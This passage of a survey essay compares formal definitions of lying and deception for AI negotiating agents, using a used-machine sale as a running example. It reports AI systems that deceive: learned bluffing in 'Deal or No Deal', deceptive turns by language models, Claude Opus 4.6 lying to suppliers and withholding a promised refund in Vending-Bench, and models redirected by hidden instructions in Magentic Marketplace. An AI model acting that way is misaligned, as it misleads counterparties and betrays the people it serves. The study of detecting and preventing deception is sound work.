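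Without the lie, the two would not have reached this agreement. The framework also lets a designer choose a "deliberate" strategy, which uses disinformation only when it has no honest response. A deliberate seller would have offered the first camera without mentioning its quality. Such an agent sometimes accepts a worse deal than it could have gotten by lying.

The labels do not quite match BIC's definitions, and the differences affect which proposals count as dishonest:

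- One of the researchers' examples of an honest proposal offers the poor camera to students at the low price and does not mention its quality. In BIC this is withholding information if the seller intends the customer not to find out. The framework lets an agent choose what to reveal, so it has no label for misleading silence.
- Suppose a seller treats "the gearbox is sound" as one hypothesis among several. The statement is in some belief sets but not in others, so it is on neither list, and the seller can assert it in an honest proposal. In BIC, a seller that believes neither the statement nor its negation is bullshitting.
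- The researchers classify the customer's agreement to join the mailing list as bullshit, because its knowledge base leaves open whether it will join. But the customer says that it would like to join and knows that it would not. On BIC's definition this is a lie about what it wants.

The definitions are more useful to the speaker than to the hearer. The framework includes an "adaptive" agent. If the other side reveals something about a matter this agent had been assuming, the agent adds it to its knowledge base. A customer of this type would store the claim that the poor camera is good. It can lie about itself but, much like an Arcol agent, it believes what the seller says. Sakama and colleagues leave detecting disinformation to future work.

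### When everybody bluffs about the price

The same paper observes, citing the philosopher Thomas Carson, that negotiators commonly misstate their bargaining positions. Kraus calls the lowest price a seller will accept its reservation price. Suppose the owner of the used machine has told the seller's agent to accept €700 or more, but the agent tells the buyer's agent that it cannot accept less than €900.

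Let $m$ be "the seller's agent will not accept less than €900". The agent communicates $m$ and believes $\neg m$. If it also intends the buyer's agent to believe $m$, it is lying in BIC. But where everyone bluffs, the agent may have no hope that the buyer will believe $m$, and may only want the buyer to think that an offer of €750 would fail. The plain definition of a lie then does not apply, but the definition of a lie with an objective still does, because it does not require the speaker to intend the hearer to believe the statement itself. Whether the bluff is a lie in BIC therefore depends on which definition one uses. Under the minimal formula $C_{ab}\,m \wedge B_a \neg m$, every such bluff is a lie.

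Requiring an intention to deceive excludes jokes, such as the exorbitant price an estate agent names for fun in one of Heidenreich's examples. A bluffer's figure may be just as hard to believe, but the bluffer wants it to change the customer's offer. One could argue that a stated limit is only a bargaining move and not an assertion, but BIC cannot express this argument because it has no separate operator for assertion.

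The buyer's agent can decide how to respond without settling the question. In an invented market, a third of sellers would accept €700, a third €800 and a third €900. All sellers in the upper two groups say that €900 is their limit, and so do half of those in the lowest group. After hearing "€900", the buyer's agent should give the three limits probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If the machine is worth €1,000 to it and it can make only one offer, its expected gains are:

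- €900: a certain gain of €100.
- €800: $0.6 \times 200 = €120$.
- €700: $0.2 \times 300 = €60$.

It should offer €800, whereas an agent that took the seller at its word would offer €900.

The buyer's agent should trust a seller only slightly less after discovering that it overstated its limit. If 90% of honest sellers and 95% of dishonest ones overstate their limits, a proven bluff raises the odds that the seller is dishonest by only about 6%. A false claim to provide a service is much stronger evidence, because honest sellers make one only by mistake. A seller that falsely says another buyer has offered €950 may have the same goal as a bluffer, but its claim is about the world, and the buyer's agent has no customary reason to discount it.

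A seller who doesn't reveal its limit is withholding information under BIC's definition, so almost every negotiator counts as dishonest. The buyer's agent should infer nothing from this silence, because sellers of every kind keep their limits private.

A seller that is silent about a worn gearbox satisfies the same formula, but here silence can be informative. If sellers with sound gearboxes usually mention them, a seller that does not is more likely to have a worn one. The buyer's agent may also look for an explanation of the low price, and the worn gearbox would provide one. Sakama's *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction* distinguishes keeping another agent from finding a correct explanation, which it treats as a form of dishonesty, from leading that agent to deduce a false conclusion.

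| Seller's conduct | Plain definitions in BIC | What the buyer's agent should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claims a service, knowing there was none | Lie | Once exposed, its other claims about goods are doubtful |
| Overstates its lowest price where everyone does | Lie only if it intends the buyer to believe the figure | Little about the price, and almost nothing about its honesty |
| Does not reveal its lowest price | Withholding | Nothing |
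| Does not reveal a worn gearbox | Withholding, if it intends the buyer not to believe in the fault | The fault is more likely, if sellers usually mention sound gearboxes |

Since BIC does not distinguish the two silences, the buyer's agent also needs to know what sellers in this market customarily disclose.

### Bluffs that a program learned

Sakama and colleagues specified the lies that their negotiators could tell, but *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats, Dauphin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a program could learn to bluff by itself. Two agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. The agents valued the items differently, and neither knew the other's values. The researchers trained a neural network on human negotiations, then let it practise and rewarded it according to the value of the items it obtained. Some of the agents showed interest in an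 item worth nothing to them so that they could later give it up as if making a concession.

The researchers called this deceit and emphasized that nobody had designed it. They reported examples rather than a rate, so a different definition would not change any count. But whether a given example is a lie depends on its wording. An agent that writes "I need the hats" makes a false claim about what it wants. If it writes "give me the hats", it makes a proposal, which is neither true nor false. The proposal can still mislead the other agent about what the first one values, as the spoofer's large bids mislead traders about demand.

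### Offers that are too good to be true

Researchers can study such offers in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, so a player can promise one move and make another. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to detect deceptive proposals by asking who would gain if the proposer broke its promise.

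Their method uses CICERO, a program by Meta that plays Diplomacy about as well as people do. CICERO can estimate how good a position will be for each player after any combination of moves. The method first translates a message into the moves that it proposes. Let $\hat{x}_b$ be the move that player $a$ asks player $b$ to make, and $\hat{x}_a$ the move that $a$ promises in return. Without the proposal $b$ would have played $x_b$, and $x_a$ is what $a$ might play if it breaks the promise. With $u_a$ and $u_b$ for the two players' estimated rewards, the researchers calculate three values:

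$$\text{Bait} = u_b(\hat{x}_b, \hat{x}_a) - u_b(x_b, \hat{x}_a)$$
$$\text{Switch} = u_b(\hat{x}_b, \hat{x}_a) - u_b(\hat{x}_b, x_a)$$
$$\text{Edge} = u_a(\hat{x}_b, x_a) - u_a(x_b, x_a)$$

The bait is what $b$ gains by accepting if $a$ keeps its word. The switch is what $b$ loses if $a$ does not, and the edge is what $a$ gains when it breaks its word and $b$ has complied.

The same calculations apply to the used machine. Suppose the seller's agent asks for €800 in advance for a machine worth €1,000 to the buyer, who could otherwise gain €50 by buying elsewhere. The bait is 200 − 50 = €150. If the seller keeps the money and sends nothing, the buyer loses €800 instead of gaining the expected €200, so the switch is €1,000. The edge is €800. All three values are large, but they would be just as large for an honest seller that asks for payment in advance, because they measure opportunity and motive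 rather than what the seller believes or intends.

Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore combined the three values with a numerical representation of the message's wording and trained a small neural network on both. The labels came from twelve earlier games in which players marked whether each of their own messages contained a lie. They marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, but only 286 of these were about deceptive moves, the kind the method is designed for. Others included false excuses and pretended loyalty.

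The test used 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies. The researchers compared their method with a neural network from the earlier study and with two uses of Llama, a language model. In the first, Llama received the message, a summary of the board and the moves that CICERO predicted for the sender, then classified the message as deceptive or not. It flagged almost half of the messages. In the second, Llama compared the promised moves with the predicted ones and flagged a message if at least half differed.

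Precision is the share of flagged messages that are lies, and recall is the share of lies that a method flags. The new method had a precision of 0.95. One of the Llama baselines reached 0.147 and the other less than 0.1, which is hardly better than flagging messages at random, since 8% of the test messages were lies.

But the new method had low recall. If 80 messages are lies and a detector flags 20 messages, 19 of them correctly, its precision is 0.95 but it misses 61 lies. The researchers had wanted high recall, so that players would stop and think before accepting a suspicious proposal. Players can take this method's warnings seriously, but they can't rely on it to catch most lies.

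The labels follow the sender's own idea of a lie, which is close to the definitions based on belief and intention. A different definition would change the count. If deception had to succeed, lies that the recipient saw through would not count. BIC's definition of withholding would add many cases, because players could mark only the messages they sent, not the plans they withheld. The second Llama baseline in effect counted any mismatch between the moves a player promised and the moves CICERO expected, which also covers sincere promises that CICERO did not expect.

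### Language models that bargain and run shops

Language models now negotiate in ordinary prose, and researchers have to define deception before they can measure it. Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tested models in four kinds of conversation, including the division of items that Lewis and colleagues had used. Their measure, belief misalignment, is based on how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth available to the speaker. They reported deceptive behaviour in about 26% of turns, even when the models' instructions seemed harmless. Belief misalignment agreed with human judgements better than the existing measures they compared it with.

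This definition is based on the effect on the listener. It can include a half-truth, which a count of false statements would miss, and an honest but clumsy explanation, because it does not require an intention to mislead. BIC's definition of a lie would exclude both, but would include lies that the listener did not believe. The 26% figure is therefore not a rate of lying, and converting it into one would require going back to the conversations.

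Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) studies the hearer's side, using a simulated market in which customers' agents look for services and businesses' agents make offers. In some tests, a business tried to win customers with invented credentials, false signs of popularity, or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Some models sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it used hidden instructions, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack.

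The researchers wrote the false claims themselves, so they did not need a definition to count deceptions. They measured where the money went, which is a sensible measure of how vulnerable a buyer is, but it groups together attacks that work differently. A false credential is a statement that the buyer's agent might believe, whereas a hidden instruction may redirect a payment without giving the agent any false belief, in which case it is not deception under definitions that require one.

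Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In February 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximise its bank balance, had falsely told suppliers that it bought exclusively from them and had promised a customer a refund that it later decided not to pay. Andon Labs identified these cases by reading the model's messages and written reasoning, without using a formal definition of deception.

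The claim of exclusivity fits the definition of a lie if the model's records of its other orders count as its beliefs. The refund is harder to classify. If the model never meant to pay, the promise was a lie about its own intention. If it meant to pay when it wrote to the customer but later changed its mind, the promise was sincere, and the model broke an obligation without lying. Firozabadi et al. would count this breach as fraud only if the model also caused the customer to believe that it had paid. A supplier or customer who sees only the messages cannot tell which of these happened. The model's written reasoning may contain some evidence if it reflects how the model reached its decision.

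## Can the definitions apply to machines whose beliefs cannot be read?

The classical definitions refer to what the speaker believes and intends. The customer who was promised a refund in Andon Labs' test could observe neither, and it is unclear what in a language model would count as a belief or an intention.

An older kind of seller's program might store an entry such as "last service: none", which its programmers could reasonably treat as a belief. A language model computes each reply from the text it is given and a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and it has no such entry. Singh objected that even full access to a program does not determine a unique set of beliefs, and this objection is harder to answer for language models than for the programs he had in mind.

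Several researchers have therefore redefined deception in terms of things that someone could in principle check, such as how an agent would act in other circumstances, what its messages conventionally mean, or who gains when a message misleads.

### Belief as a way of acting

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses definitions that Ward and other colleagues proposed in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. The definitions apply to a structural causal game, which is a diagram of which events influence which and what each agent observes before it decides, with probabilities and payoffs attached. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it has observed. A system counts as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A script that sends "serviced" whatever happens is therefore not an agent, and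 any deception would be its owner's.

The definitions refer only to behaviour:

- An agent believes $\varphi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\varphi$ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that $\varphi$ is false.
- An agent intends to cause an outcome if the outcome gave it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. Roughly, if the outcome were certain to happen anyway, the agent would not mind switching to the alternative.
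- Agent $S$ deceives agent $T$ about $\varphi$ if $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision, $T$ falsely believes $\varphi$, and $S$ does not believe $\varphi$.

Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which it is, and either defends or retreats. A target sees this and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. A weak signaller's payoffs are:

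| Weak signaller's action | Target does not attack | Target attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defends | 2 | 0 |
| Retreats | 3 | 1 |

In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Neither can gain by changing only its own policy. A weak signaller that retreated would get 1 instead of 2, and a target that attacked a defender would be right only one time in ten.

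Now suppose that the signaller is weak. It defends, and the target holds back. Each part of the definition can be checked in turn:

1. The target acts as it would if it had observed a strong signaller. If it had observed a weak one, it would have attacked. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false.
2. The honest alternative for the signaller is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. If the target were never going to attack, the honest policy would earn a weak signaller 3 instead of 2, and the signaller would choose it. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack.
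3. The signaller does not believe that it is strong.

The signaller has deceived the target, and nobody needed to look inside either of them.

The third condition holds for an odd reason, however. The signaller defends regardless of what it observes about itself, so by the definition it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, although it has just observed which it is. A seller's agent that reads the file and then says "serviced" in every case is in the same position. The test does not distinguish this agent from one that never opened the file, so it does not separate a lie from bullshit.

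The belief reappears in a decision that depends on the file. In the invented market, a fine stopped the liar but not the bullshitter. Under that fine, the liar's messages vary with what it has read, so by the test's standard it has a belief. Finding out what a program believes may therefore require giving it a reason to act on the belief.

The same holds for the buyer. With the earlier values of €1,000 for a machine with a service and €600 for one without, the buyer's agent buys at €850 only if it expects a service, so its purchase shows that belief. At €590 it would buy either way, so it has no belief about the service in this sense, even if the seller has convinced it. A lie that does not affect the purchase therefore does not count as deception here. This is convenient for a court awarding damages, but it departs from the ordinary meaning of "deception".

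### Training an agent not to deceive

A program can apply these definitions because they refer only to behaviour. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that works out what each agent believes and intends in every possible starting situation of a game, and reports whether a policy is deceptive in any of those situations. They then compared two ways of using the definitions in training.

One method, path-specific objectives, cuts the link between the signaller's action and the target's decision during training. In the war game, the signaller then learns only from the point it earns for the suitable action, and becomes honest. The other method, shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe. When training finds a better policy, the agent adopts it only if it passes the checker.

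The researchers also built a second game to distinguish between the two methods. The signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2), and the target has to bet on it after hearing the signaller's report. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right. One time in ten, it gains more if the target bets on the next number up (or on 0 if the number is 2). Since this is rare, the target does best by following every report.

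| Training method | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| No precaution | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Path-specific objectives | Best honest policy | Honest, but learned nothing |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

Cutting the link failed in the number game because the signaller can earn points only by influencing the target. A seller's agent trained this way could neither lie to a buyer nor usefully inform one.

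These toy experiments from 2023 gave each agent one move and kept the target's policy fixed. The researchers presented them as a proof of concept and warned that checking every situation might become intractable in realistic problems. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from. The belief misalignment measure that Abdulhai and colleagues applied to language models in 2025 is less demanding because it leaves out the speaker's intent.

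### What a message means and what it does

Economists had another reason to separate lies from intentions. They study games in which one player knows something and the other must act on the first player's report. Sobel's definitions for these games, in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), separate several things that the logical formulas combine.

The sender observes the state of the world, $\theta$, and sends a message. Some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "the state is one of these". Such a message is a lie if the state the sender observed is not among them, and true otherwise. It is the whole truth if it names only the actual state. The sender's aims do not matter, so irony usually counts as lying. In partial support, Sobel cites an experiment in which Coleman and Kay asked people which of eight stories contained a lie. The stories varied in whether a statement was false,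 whether the speaker believed it false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three factors affected the answers, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

Sobel's definition is easy to apply to a seller's agent when the file is part of its input. "Serviced this year" has its ordinary English meaning, and a log shows what the agent received. The definition works less well when a language model makes a claim based on its training, because nobody can identify when it observed the fact. It also does not cover bullshit, because it assumes that the sender always knows the state.

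Deception, by contrast, depends on what the receiver comes to believe. Let $\mu(\cdot\mid m)$ be the probabilities that the receiver assigns to the possible states after message $m$. The message is deceptive in state $\theta$ if the sender could have sent another message $n$, which leaves $\theta$ possible, such that

$$\mu(\cdot\mid m) = \lambda\,\mu(\cdot\mid n) + (1-\lambda)\,\rho \qquad \text{with } 0 \le \lambda < 1 \text{ and } \rho(\theta) = 0$$

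Here $\rho$ is a probability distribution that assigns zero probability to the true state. The formula means that the beliefs after $m$ are a mixture of the beliefs after $n$ and $\rho$.

In the invented market, the claim "serviced" brings the probability of a service to 0.8. Admitting that there was no service lowers it to 0.05, since only an honest but mistaken seller would admit this falsely. If the seller knows that there was no service, the claim gives the truth a probability of 0.2, whereas an admission would have given it 0.95. The claim is therefore deceptive, with $\lambda$ at about 0.21.

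When everybody exaggerates, people can lie without deceiving anyone. Suppose the machines on sale deserve one to four stars out of five for their condition, and every seller adds a star. Buyers know this and subtract one. Every rating is a lie, but nobody is deceived because the buyers' beliefs are accurate. Sobel mentions inflated sales talk and letters of recommendation as real cases.

Suppose a seller knows the custom but truthfully gives its machine four stars. Buyers conclude that it deserves three. The rating is true but deceptive, because "five stars" would have led them to the right belief. A program trained never to state a falsehood would do badly in this market, and so would its customers.

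Silence can be deceptive too, if the sender could have brought the receiver closer to the truth by speaking, so a negotiator that keeps its lowest price to itself is deceptive. Sobel defines harm separately and calls a message damaging if a different one would have led the receiver to a better decision. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, combines deception and harm. Under its guidelines, a practice is deceptive only if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and has a material effect. If a buyer would have bought a machine anyway, at any price asked, a false claim about its service could be deceptive under Sobel's definition but not under the Commission's.

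Sobel's account still depends on one mental state, the sender's expectation of how the receiver will take the message. The probabilities $\mu$ represent this expectation, which Sobel calls a theory of mind. For a program that has no such expectation, an analyst would have to use the receiver's actual response instead. Deception would then no longer imply that the sender had any idea how the receiver would respond.

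### Signals that mislead and pay

Biologists need a definition of deception that does not rely on theory of mind, since fireflies mislead one another but presumably have no expectations. Fallis and Lewis's *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* discusses the best-known formal account of such deception, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms gave in 2010. On his account, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and it leaves the sender better off, and the receiver worse off, than if the receiver had known the truth.

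One game has served as the main test case. Fallis and Lewis illustrate it with an imaginary species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, with equal probability. A female sends a signal, and a male then chooses where to mate. In each cell her payoff comes first:

| Female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
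| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, and aquatic females send a different one. When a male receives the shared signal, the female is equally likely to be either type, and his best choice is the beach. Skyrms counts the signal as deceptive when an amphibious female sends it. It raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get from a male that knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10.

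Fallis and Lewis object that this counts too many signals as misleading. They compare the signal to a game with a ball under one of three cups. If you lift one cup and find nothing, the probability for each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is the wrong one, but you have learned something true and nobody has misled you. The male has learned exactly as much from the signal. By the reasoning they reject, a seller that truthfully rules out one of three possible faults would also be misleading its buyer.

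They also consider Skyrms's notion of benefit too broad. In another of their games, the sender gets a payoff of 4 by sending a misleading signal in a state where it would get nothing if the receiver knew the state. But it could get 12 by sending a different signal that misleads nobody. The supposed benefit does not explain why the sender uses the misleading signal, and the sender may do so by accident.

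They nevertheless keep the core of the account, that a deceptive signal misleads and benefits its sender, but replace the details. A signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. If the female is amphibious, the male starts with a score of 0.67, and the shared signal improves it to 0.5. If the females instead mix their signals so that he assigns probabilities of 7/9 to terrestrial and 2/9 to amphibious, his score worsens to 1.21, and she has misled him.

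The benefit must keep the signal in use. The signal may be part of a stable equilibrium, or it may benefit the sender more than the sender's average signal in that state and so become more common over time. This requirement replaces intent as the way to separate deception from accident. It suits programs that learn from reward, because training makes better-rewarded behaviour more frequent. The market-making algorithm that learns to spoof could satisfy it without representing anyone's beliefs. Fallis and Lewis drop the condition that the receiver must lose, since people also deceive others to help them.

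### Too few deceptions, and still too many

The repaired definition excludes some cases that look like deception. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, then eat the males that respond. Once the males' responses have adjusted to how common the predators are, the signal means only that a mate or a predator is nearby, which is true. Fallis and Lewis accept that the signal is then no longer deceptive. By the same reasoning, a fraudulent shop that copies an honest shop's page would not count as deceptive if buyers knew how common such copies are.

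*Animal deception and the content of signals*, a later paper by Fallis and Lewis, offers a new account of what a signal means, on which mimicry does mislead its victim. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) instead starts from mimicry. It defines a trait as deceptive if its function is to cause the same representation in the receiver as some model would, but with false content, by partly copying that model. A stick insect's shape functions to make predators register a twig. The shape need not be a signal, and the insect need not intend anything. A false "serviced" likewise works by exactly copying what an honest seller writes. One would still have to establish that the program's design or training gave the claim this function, which requires knowing the program's history as well as its messages.

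Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that the functional accounts count too many cases as deception, and that the corrected test does too. He treats the two parties as jointly managing a channel that turns states into acts. In the mating game, the best arrangement for the females gives them an average payoff of 10 and the males 8.67, while the best arrangement for the males gives the females 4.67 and the males 10. Martínez works out a compromise exactly halfway between the two, which gives the females 7.33 and the males 9.33.

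To reach it, amphibious females send the beach signal 30% of the time and terrestrial females send it 70% of the time. A male that receives it from an amphibious female gives her true type a probability of 0.3, slightly less than before, and the terrestrial type 0.7. His Brier score worsens from 0.67 to 0.98, and he is also worse informed by two other standard measures. She gets 10, whereas her other signal would have given her 2. The signal is misleading and benefits the sender, although it is part of an arrangement that a neutral mediator might have designed.

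Martínez concludes only that it is wrong to speak of manipulation here, and does not reject the word "deception". Fallis and Lewis could agree, since their definition of deception does not require the receiver to lose. The example suggests that a buyer's agent should not judge a partner by single messages. The agent might do well to stay with a partner that sometimes misleads it if the alternative is a partner that sends no messages.

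### One claim under every definition

The table compares the accounts using the sale of the used machine. The price is €850, and the machine was not serviced, but the seller's agent writes "serviced this year" to get the sale. The buyer's agent raises its probability that the machine was serviced from 0.5 to 0.8 and buys it. The columns differ only in what the seller's agent had seen.

| Definition | It read that there was no service | It never opened the file | A forged invoice fooled it |
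|---|---|---|---|
| Lie (Sakama and colleagues) | Yes, if it believed the file | No, bullshit | No |
| Deception (Sahbane and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lie (Sobel) | Yes | Not covered | No |
| Deception (Sobel) | Yes | Not covered | No |
| Deception (Skyrms) | Yes | Yes | Only if such errors are systematic |
| Deception (Fallis and Lewis) | Yes, if sales keep the claim in use | Yes, if sales keep the claim in use | Only if sales keep the error in use |
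| Deception (Artiga and Paternotte) | Yes, if the claim has the function of passing for an honest one | The same | Only if the error has that function |

The last column matters most for learned programs. Suppose an agent reads invoices carelessly, and its mistakes in the seller's favour lead to sales while its other mistakes do not. Training by reward will keep the carelessness that leads to sales and remove the rest. The agent then believes every claim it makes, at least as far as its behaviour shows, so it is honest under the definitions based on belief but deceptive under the functional ones. A buyer has good reason to want a word for such an agent, because more accurate invoices alone would not correct its behaviour.

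The accounts divide differently on the war game. A weak signaller that defends deceives the target according to Sahbane and colleagues, and also according to Sobel, since a retreat would have brought the target closer to the truth. The signaller does not lie, because defending has no accepted meaning. It also does not mislead by the test that Fallis and Lewis first proposed, because all signallers defend and the target's probability of facing a strong one stays at 0.9. Sobel compares the receiver's beliefs after a message with those a different message would have produced, while Fallis and Lewis compare them with the receiver's beliefs before the message. If every seller in a market always claims to offer a service, the claim is deceptive by Sobel's standard but merely uninformative by Fallis and Lewis's.

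### What the other side of a deal can measure

The owner of a seller's agent can apply the causal test directly by giving the program the same conversation twice, once with a file that records a service and once with a file that does not, and comparing the replies. The owner can also change the reward for a sale. With access to the model's internal numbers, the owner could train a classifier to recognise states that accompany lies, but someone would first have to label the examples, as with the program trained to recognise spoofing.

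Even a good classifier would leave the buyer with doubts. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. If 10% of all claims are lies, two thirds of the flagged claims are lies. If only 1% of all claims are lies, the share falls to about 15%. The buyer would also be getting the result from the seller's owner, who has an interest in it.

A buyer's agent without access can still run a crude version of the causal test by changing what the seller stands to gain. It could ask about the same machine in two separate conversations, once as a customer that pays extra for a recent service and once as one that wants the machine for spare parts. If the seller's agent reports a service only to the first customer, that suggests its answer depends on the customer and not on the file. A single contradiction proves little, because language models can vary their answers at random. If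 each answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong at random, two answers will disagree 18% of the time. Ten conversations whose answers divide neatly by type of customer would be stronger evidence. However, a seller that recognises the test can avoid detection by answering consistently.

Sarkadi and colleagues draw on a theory of human deception which holds that liars are more likely to give themselves away under a heavier mental load. Detailed questions raise that load for people, but they may have less effect on a program that can reread the whole conversation before each reply.

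Gregory McWhirter, whose proposal Fallis and Lewis also examine, defines deception as an individual's misuse of a signal, to its own benefit, compared with how senders in general use it. In the invented market, a seller that always claims that there is a service is right half the time, while sellers in general are right 80% of the time, so it misuses the claim when there is no service. A buyer's agent can estimate both figures from inspections of past dealings, without knowing what the seller believes. If five of a seller's ten claims have failed, this record is about nine times as likely from a seller that is right half the time as from one that is right 80% of the time.

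Fallis and Lewis reject misuse as a definition of deception. If all senders mislead in the same way, none diverges from the rest. A sender can also diverge by being more informative than the others, for instance by using a signal only when it rules out a state that the others leave open. Honest sellers with unusually poor records would also look like misusers. A buyer's agent can therefore use the measure to decide how far to discount a claim, and in this example the measure needs five bad machines to work.

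## Could agents do without the definitions?

A buyer who pays €850 for a machine worth €600 loses €250, whether the seller lied, guessed or made an honest mistake. A designer might conclude that the buyer's agent needs protection from loss, not a theory of lying. Ramchurn and colleagues describe two ways to cope with untrustworthy partners. An agent can form beliefs about how honest each partner is, or the rules of the interaction can force everyone to be trustworthy. Definitions of deception help an agent judge its partners, but it would have little need to do so if good rules, checks and prices could limit the damage from any false claim.

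### Rules that make honesty pay

Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules so that self-interested agents behave in a desired way, such as telling the truth. Rules are incentive compatible if no agent gains by misreporting what it knows or wants.

The best-known example is the second-price auction, also called the Vickrey auction. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the used machine is worth €1,000 to the buyer's agent:

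| Agent's bid | Highest rival bid is €900 | Highest rival bid is €1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| €850 | Does not win | Does not win |
| €1,000 (honest) | Wins, pays €900, gains €100 | Does not win |
| €1,200 | Wins, pays €900, gains €100 | Wins, pays €1,100, loses €100 |

An honest bid is never worse than any other bid, because the agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If winners paid their own bids, an honest bidder would gain nothing by winning, so every bidder would have a reason to understate its value.

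The auction gets honest bids without anyone defining dishonesty, but it doesn't make the auctioneer or the seller honest. If only the auctioneer sees the bids, it could falsely report a rival bid of €990 and charge the winner €90 too much. Ramchurn and colleagues note that bidders can trust an open auction more in this respect, because everyone hears the bids. If the seller lied about the service, every bidder would honestly bid what a serviced machine is worth to it, and the winner would overpay.

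Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, apply the same approach to agents' disputes about what is true. They use a standard model in which some arguments defeat others. A cautious judge accepts every argument that nothing defeats, rejects the arguments that these defeat, and repeats the process with what is left until no further step is possible. The judge then rejects any arguments that remain.

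The following dispute is invented, but its arguments defeat one another as in one of Rahwan and Larson's examples:

| Argument | Who can make it | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The mechanic left the workshop on good terms and now works for the seller | Seller | 2 |
| 2. The workshop dismissed the mechanic, so his accusation is spite | Workshop | 3 |
| 3. The mechanic says that the workshop made up entries in its log | Buyer | 4 and 5 |
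| 4. The log records a service this year | Seller | |
| 5. The log records a sound gearbox | Seller | |

If everyone reveals everything, the judge accepts argument 1 and rejects argument 2. Nothing then defeats argument 3, the mechanic's accusation, so the judge accepts it and rejects the seller's claims about the service and the gearbox. The seller wins one argument. If the seller hides argument 1, the judge accepts argument 2, rejects argument 3, and accepts both of the seller's claims, so the seller wins two arguments.

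Rahwan and Larson say that an argument indirectly defeats another if an odd number of defeats leads from the first to the second, as three lead from argument 1 to argument 4. They prove that an agent never benefits from hiding arguments if no agent has arguments that defeat one another, directly or indirectly, and each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible. This is because a new argument can overturn an accepted argument only if it defeats that argument directly or indirectly.

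They also claim the converse, that honesty is always the best strategy only if no agent has such arguments, but their proof uses a single example. Suppose the seller also has an auditor's report confirming the log, which defeats argument 3. If the seller then reveals everything, the judge accepts all of its arguments, even though argument 1 still indirectly defeats arguments 4 and 5. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé's *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* gives a similar example for agents that want only one particular argument accepted.

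Agents might also invent arguments. The 2008 paper rules this out by assuming a verifier that can check whether an agent is in a position to make an argument, and that expels any agent it catches. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé drop the verifier. For agents that each want one argument accepted, they prove that an agent gains nothing by hiding or inventing arguments under two conditions: none of its own arguments directly or indirectly defeats the one it wants accepted, and no argument it lacks defends that one. The dispute above fails the second condition, because the workshop's argument defends the seller's claim about the service. Few real disputes would meet that condition, since a seller can usually invent a fact that would help.

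These results don't depend on beliefs. An agent hides an argument if it has the argument but doesn't reveal it, and invents one if it reveals an argument it doesn't have. Heidenreich objects that invention in this sense can include bullshit as well as lies, but the difference hardly matters for a platform meant to discourage both.

A more serious limitation is that somebody must control the rules and know what the agents want. The seller will reveal argument 1 if it cares only about clearing its new employee's name, but will hide it if it wants to sell the machine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's postal agents likewise gained or lost by lying, depending on the kind of deal and the map. A buyer's agent that deals directly with a stranger may have no designer to set the rules. Even on a platform, expulsion is a weak threat if a cheat can return under a new identity, a problem that Ramchurn and colleagues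 identify in open systems. They conclude that rules and judgements about individual partners complement each other.

### What a signature proves

Verification asks less of the designer, because it doesn't depend on the agents' motives. Google and its partners announced a major attempt at it, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Its further standardisation takes place at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent could buy the used machine while its owner is away:

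1. The owner sets limits, such as acceptable items, permitted sellers and a maximum price, and approves them on a screen that no language model controls. This produces a signed document, an "open mandate", that only the owner's agent can use.
2. The seller draws up an order and signs it.
3. The buyer's agent signs a "closed mandate" for that order. The mandate includes a hash, a short code calculated from the signed order, which would change if anyone altered the order.
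4. The seller and the provider of the payment details check the signatures and the owner's limits. Ordinary code does this, not a language model.
5. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

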